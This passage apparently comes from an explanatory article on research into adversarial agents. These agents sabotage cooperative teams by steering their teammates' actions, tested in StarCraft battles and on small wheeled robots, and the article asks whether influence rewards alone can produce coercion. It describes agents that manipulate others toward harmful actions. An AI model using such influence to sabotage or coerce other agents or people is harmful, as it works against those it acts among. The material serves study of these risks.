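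Undecided victims don't necessarily fail, so the researchers also had to specify which direction of influence was harmful. They trained a second learner to pick, for each victim, the action that would hurt the whole team most, and rewarded the adversary for moving the victims towards those actions. An attacker, like the designer of a cooperative agent, needs information about who gains and who loses.

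### How much damage the saboteur did

The finished method did more damage than four competing attacks in 10 of 12 simulated tasks. Six were StarCraft battles, and in the other six, agents moved a simulated body together, each controlling different joints. In one battle, the victims reached the enemy in two groups and spread their shots over many targets instead of concentrating on one.

Li, Guo and colleagues also tested the new attack on ten small wheeled robots that had learned to gather in one place. The adversary's score increased with the distances between the robots. Over ten trials for each method, the new attack scored on average 5.43 higher than the best competitor, a statistically significant difference. Under the other attacks, the adversary drove away and the rest gathered as usual. Only the new attack got another robot to leave the group and join the adversary.

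These results are about the modified measure. The evidence that ordinary mutual information weakens an attack comes from only two of the simulated tasks, and conformity isn't the only possible explanation. The modified measure also did worse when its weight was too high, which the researchers attribute to unstable training and accumulating prediction errors. Either problem could have affected the mutual-information runs as well. Another possible explanation is that mutual information rewards an adversary for varying its actions, while the most damaging action might be the same every time.

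A second test supports their explanation more directly. When the researchers put $H(B\,|\,A)$ back into the full method, the attack got weaker in both tasks. In one task, it did less damage than an attack with no influence term.

### Whether influence alone has led to coercion

In both studies, the researchers built the hostility into the agent's objective. The dungeon villain's score fell when the player had more options, and the saboteur earned reward when its team failed. The influence term helped the villain find the player, but in its ordinary form it often hindered the saboteur.

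Guckelsberger and colleagues come closest to describing an agent driven by influence alone. They write that a character that considered only transfer empowerment would move closer to the player, but they don't report what it would do next. The saboteur always had a hostile reward as well as its influence term.

None of these experiments showed coercion arising from an influence reward alone, and neither of the hostile ones was suited to finding it. A threat works by changing what the victim chooses. The dungeon software treats every player action as equally likely, so in its calculations no threat could change the player's choice. The saboteur's victims did react to what they saw, but their policies were frozen, so they couldn't learn from punishment to give in.

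Research on other kinds of agents has the same gap. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) distinguishes persuasion, deception and coercion by how each intervenes in the target's decision-making, and notes that between AI agents coercion "has not been evaluated as an isolated capability". Shah and colleagues mention that empowerment could also measure influence over others, but they leave this for future work, and their agents treat one another as interference rather than as targets.

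For a simple first test of harm in the lava arena, a researcher could set the first two weights in the villain's score to zero, leaving only transfer empowerment, and let the character push and heal. If the health table is a good guide, the character should prefer the player to be injured and within reach. To test for threats as well, the researcher would need a player that learns and a character whose software predicts the player's responses.
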